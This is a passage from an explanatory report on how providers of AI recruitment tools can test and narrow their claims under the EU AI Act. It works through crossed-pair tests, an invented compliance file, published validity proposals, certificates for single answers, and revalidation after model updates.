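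| Uses the stated rule | Crossed pairs, scored by pair, on which surface-only baselines do no better than chance | The tool often gives the same answer when the rule reverses the right one |
| Does not use a named forbidden cue | Pairs that differ only in that cue, with an equally small neutral edit as a control | Answers change more often, or more in one direction, than after the neutral edit |

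Each claim needs its own test. A tool could pass the crossed-pair test, which uses clean typed CVs, and still be inaccurate at an agency that receives mostly scanned CVs.

The table has no row for "understands job requirements" because none of these tests is broad enough to support that claim. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a claim of general ability would require several tests of that ability to agree with each other, with scores distinguishable from those on tests of other abilities. A provider also cannot check its test against an accepted standard for understanding, because none exists. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applied Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to loss of control and left out the comparison with a standard because that subject has no accepted standard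 either.

### A worked file for the recruitment tool

Suppose the company rebuilds the tool and trains it on CVs that are each paired with several requirements. In its draft brochure, the company promises a tool that is "accurate at any agency" and "judges every applicant fairly against your own requirement". It splits this promise into the four claims in the table and writes a dated test plan. The legal duties cited below are real, but the company, its choice of tests and all its figures are invented.

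The plan sets a pass mark for each test and the narrower wording the company will adopt if the tool fails. Article 9 requires the company to define its metrics and thresholds in advance, but the Act doesn't require fallback wording. Setting the pass marks first also holds the company to them, as it held Sadhu and colleagues to theirs when their readout narrowly missed the mark.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity. An assessor should judge a pass mark by how severe and reversible the errors are and what the alternatives are. The company has two recruiters take the crossed test first. They get both answers right for about 93% of the CVs, so the company sets the tool's pass mark at 85%.

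It also tests the pairs with two models. One is given only the CV, and the other counts the words shared by the CV and the requirement. Both score about 50%, so neither cue is enough to pass.

The ranges in brackets in the next table are 95% confidence intervals. For every requirement except the masked one, the tool passes only if the whole interval meets the threshold.

| Test | Pass mark | Result | Outcome | Annex IV record |
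|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, 2,000 applications | At least 93% | 95% (94.0–96.0) | Pass | Points 2(g) and 3 |
| Cross-dataset accuracy, three agencies, 1,000 applications each | At least 85% at each | 91% (89.2–92.8), 89% (87.1–90.9), 86% (83.8–88.2) | Fail at the third | Points 2(g) and 3 |
| Margin over the CV-only model | At least 5 points | 7 points (5.5–8.5) | Pass | Point 4 |
| Requirement masked, 2,000 applications | Tool declines at least 90% | 93% | Pass | Points 2(g) and 2(b) |
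| Crossed pairs, 200 CVs, driving and warehouse jobs | Both answers right for at least 85% | 94% (91–97) | Pass | Point 2(g) |
| Crossed pairs, 200 CVs, nursing and care jobs | Both answers right for at least 85% | 62% (55–69) | Fail | Points 2(g) and 3 |
| Man's first name changed to a woman's, 1,000 CVs | At most 2 points more changed answers than after an edit to the hobbies | 0.2 points more (−1.0 to 1.4) | Pass | Point 2(g) |

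Most of the evidence fits under point 2(g), which covers testing procedures, metrics and signed test reports. The surface-only margin belongs under point 4, where the provider explains why its metrics are appropriate. It shows how much of the 95% a model could reach without the requirement. The masking result can go under point 2(b), which covers the system's general logic. It is the weakest evidence in the file because developers can train a tool to decline.

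The important failure is in nursing and care jobs. The tool got both answers right for only 124 of the 200 CVs there, and for the other 76 it gave the same answer to both requirements. Its accuracy still looks respectable when each answer is counted separately, because 324 of the 400 answers, or 81%, were right.

Pooling the two groups of jobs would give 78%, which also fails but doesn't show where the problem is. Mukundan and colleagues warn against this kind of averaging because strong evidence on one point can hide a serious weakness on another.

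The company now has to replace its draft.

| Draft wording | Wording the results support |
|---|---|
| "Accurate" | "Right about 95% of applications at the agency that supplied the training data" |
| "Accurate at any agency" | "Right about 86% to 91% of applications at three other agencies. Test on your own applications before use." |
| "Judges every applicant against your own requirement" | "In driving and warehouse jobs, the verdict depends on the certificate you require. In nursing and care jobs it often does not, and a recruiter must check every verdict." |
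| "Fair" | "Changing a man's first name to a woman's had no measurable effect on verdicts" |

The last replacement is narrow because a test of first names can't rule out that the system uses other cues, such as a career break or a women's college. The company could add pairs for these, but no number of pairs would support the claim "uses no forbidden cue" without a list of the cues.

If the company prefers its original wording for care jobs, it can retrain the tool and test it on new pairs. The report of the failed test stays in the file, since Annex IV requires all test reports. Article 13 also requires the company to tell agencies about known circumstances that affect accuracy.

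Mukundan and colleagues point out that a restriction recorded only in technical documentation may have little effect on how people use a system. They want interfaces and staff procedures to include the restriction. The company could set the tool to issue a final verdict for a care vacancy only after a recruiter has confirmed it.

### What published proposals would require

The worked file resembles the "Validity Case" that Mukundan and colleagues propose, a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim that supports a decision about a person. They distinguish four findings. If a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the evidence is insufficient, the institution must collect more, narrow the use or hold off. If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution suspends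 the affected use and reconsiders past decisions. Under this last rule, an agency that had already used the tool for care jobs would have to reconsider the nurses it turned away.

In the paper's hiring example, an employer wants to automatically reject applicants whom a model predicts will leave within a year. Managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The model predicts well for past employees, but this doesn't show that it measures diligence, that it works for people the employer would never have hired, or that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. An assessor would require the employer to withdraw the statement about diligence and would not approve automatic rejection until the employer had evidence for the other two claims. According to the paper, the Validity Case could form part of a conformity assessment, but its effectiveness still needs testing.

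*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) works from the law instead. It groups the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, divides these into 48 smaller ones and attaches 66 checks. Of these checks, 53 are controls, such as audits, records and assigned responsibilities, and 13 are tests, including tests of encryption and energy use. The only check under accuracy is whether the system's confidence scores match its performance. The shortcut tool could pass this check, since a tool that ignores the requirement can still be perfectly calibrated.

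None of the 66 checks removes an input or changes a single fact. Some cover explanations of individual outputs, such as the features that contributed most. Another collects validation evidence and links it to the intended purpose, and crossed pairs would fit there. Buscemi and colleagues don't claim that their list is exhaustive, and they invite others to extend it. They are testing it on a system that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of Scania vehicles. The planned evidence includes detection rates, speed under heavy traffic and robustness to noise. An equivalent of the crossed pairs might compare recorded traffic with the same traffic plus one attack.

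A provider can't solve the problem by borrowing a published benchmark, because many benchmarks come with little evidence of what they measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 78% defined the ability in question, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. One of the review's eight recommendations is an error analysis to check whether failures correlate with something other than the target ability. In the recruitment file, this would mean checking whether the 76 failed care pairs share a feature, such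 as long CVs.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023, which asks developers to demonstrate validity and reliability before deployment. According to Mukundan and colleagues, the accompanying playbook covers proxies for qualities such as "hireability" and treats spurious correlations as a validation problem. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports, in a review of 52 studies of evaluation practice, that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more recently reminded evaluators to acknowledge the fundamental limits of measurement. Such general guidance asks providers to look for shortcuts but leaves them to choose the test and the pass mark.

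### Certificates for single answers

A system can also be built to show the evidence for each answer. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What You See Is What You Certify* with computer-drawn birds from 50 classes, each with a unique combination of five parts such as beak, wing and tail. The system names a bird's parts, and a fixed table lists the parts of each class. The system issues a certificate only if the parts it names fit exactly one class, and otherwise abstains.

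The researchers left ten classes out of training, though every part still appeared in other classes. A standard model that named all the parts from the whole picture issued certificates for 46% of the new birds, and 93% of those certificates were wrong. It had learned which parts usually occur together, so it could report a wing that matched the beak instead of the wing in the picture. The table was correct, so the errors came from the model's answers about the parts.

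Their own design crops each part out of the picture and classifies it separately, so the beak can't influence the answer about the wing. It issued certificates for 52% of the new birds, and 0.4% of those certificates were wrong. Certificates were more reliable when several parts ruled out every other class. In a further analysis, all 22 wrong certificates depended on a single part to exclude the nearest alternative, and none of the 1,195 certificates with at least two such parts was wrong.

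The recruitment tool could use the same design. One component would extract the applicant's certificate, another would extract the required one, and a fixed rule would compare them. The final step would then use the requirement by design, and the company could show the welder the two entries that led to her rejection.

The components could still misread their inputs. On photographs of real traffic signs, where many signs differ in only one element, 67% of Ngo and colleagues' certificates for new signs were wrong. Separating the parts also lowered accuracy on familiar birds to 60.5%, compared with 69.6% for the standard model. A certificate of this kind therefore needs its own error rate, measured on combinations absent from the training data.

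### Who runs the tests, and who sees them

The law lets the provider of a recruitment tool assess its own product, so the company that benefits from a pass also writes the pairs, chooses the pass marks and signs the reports. Mukundan and colleagues propose an independent assessment where consequences are severe, assumptions are contested or incentives threaten the credibility of the review. Hiring could meet all three conditions.

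An outsider could still repeat much of the testing in the file. Sadhu and colleagues' readout needs a model's internal activations, which they describe as an advantage for self-monitoring but not for outside auditing. Testing with crossed pairs requires only sending in applications and reading the answers, so a national authority could do it, as could a staffing agency before it signs a contract.

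Publishing the pairs would help outsiders check them but also let developers train on them. Bean and colleagues recommend withholding some test items and checking for contamination, meaning test items that appear in training data. Contamination can occur even when developers act in good faith. It has probably raised scores over time on GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems.

The company could put its method, 20 sample pairs and a digital fingerprint of the rest in the file, and show an authority all the pairs on request. The people who write the pairs shouldn't also train the tool. If the tool sends applications to another company's model, that company could see the test items too, so the contract should forbid it from training on them.

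Cost is a serious concern for small firms, but the crossed pairs aren't the main expense. A recruiter would need about 40 hours to decide the right answers for 400 CVs. Collecting 3,000 labelled applications from three other agencies is probably harder, since it needs their cooperation and a legal basis for sharing personal data. Buscemi and colleagues expect some support to come from European testing facilities and regulatory sandboxes, where authorities supervise the testing of new systems. A small firm can also save money by claiming less. If it sells only to the agency that supplied its data, and promises accuracy there without mentioning the requirement, it can leave out the cross-dataset test and the crossed pairs.

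### When the system changes or learns the test

If the recruitment tool depends on another company's general-purpose language model, and that company replaces the model six months after the assessment, the test reports no longer describe the system in use. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The tool's provider may not know whether the new model affects compliance until it reruns the tests.

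Mukundan and colleagues would require revalidation after certain changes, including a new model, and would name someone with the power to suspend use. Buscemi and colleagues also expect providers to reassess their systems after model updates. Repeating the crossed test takes little work because the right answers are already settled. If the tool now gets both answers right for 171 of the 200 driving and warehouse CVs instead of 188, the share falls to 85.5%, with an interval of about 81% to 90%. That misses the pass mark, so the company would have to withdraw the remaining claim about using the requirement or return to the old model. A contract that fixes the model version would let the company test a new model before switching.

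A developer can also train a system to pass the test. This isn't always a problem, because a tool that learned from crossed pairs to compare certificates with requirements would have learned to do what the developer claims. But it is hard to distinguish that tool from one that learned only the format of the test. Dong and colleagues' models, for example, got better at the kind of paired test they had practised but not consistently at related ones.

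An assessor should therefore reserve some pairs that differ in kind from the published ones and were written by people who had no part in the training. If the tool learned from pairs that swap one certificate for another, the reserved pairs could test expiry dates, or a requirement that either of two certificates would meet. If it gets both answers right for 94% of the familiar pairs and 40% of the reserved ones, the company could claim that the tool checks which certificate an applicant holds, but not that it applies whatever requirement the employer writes.
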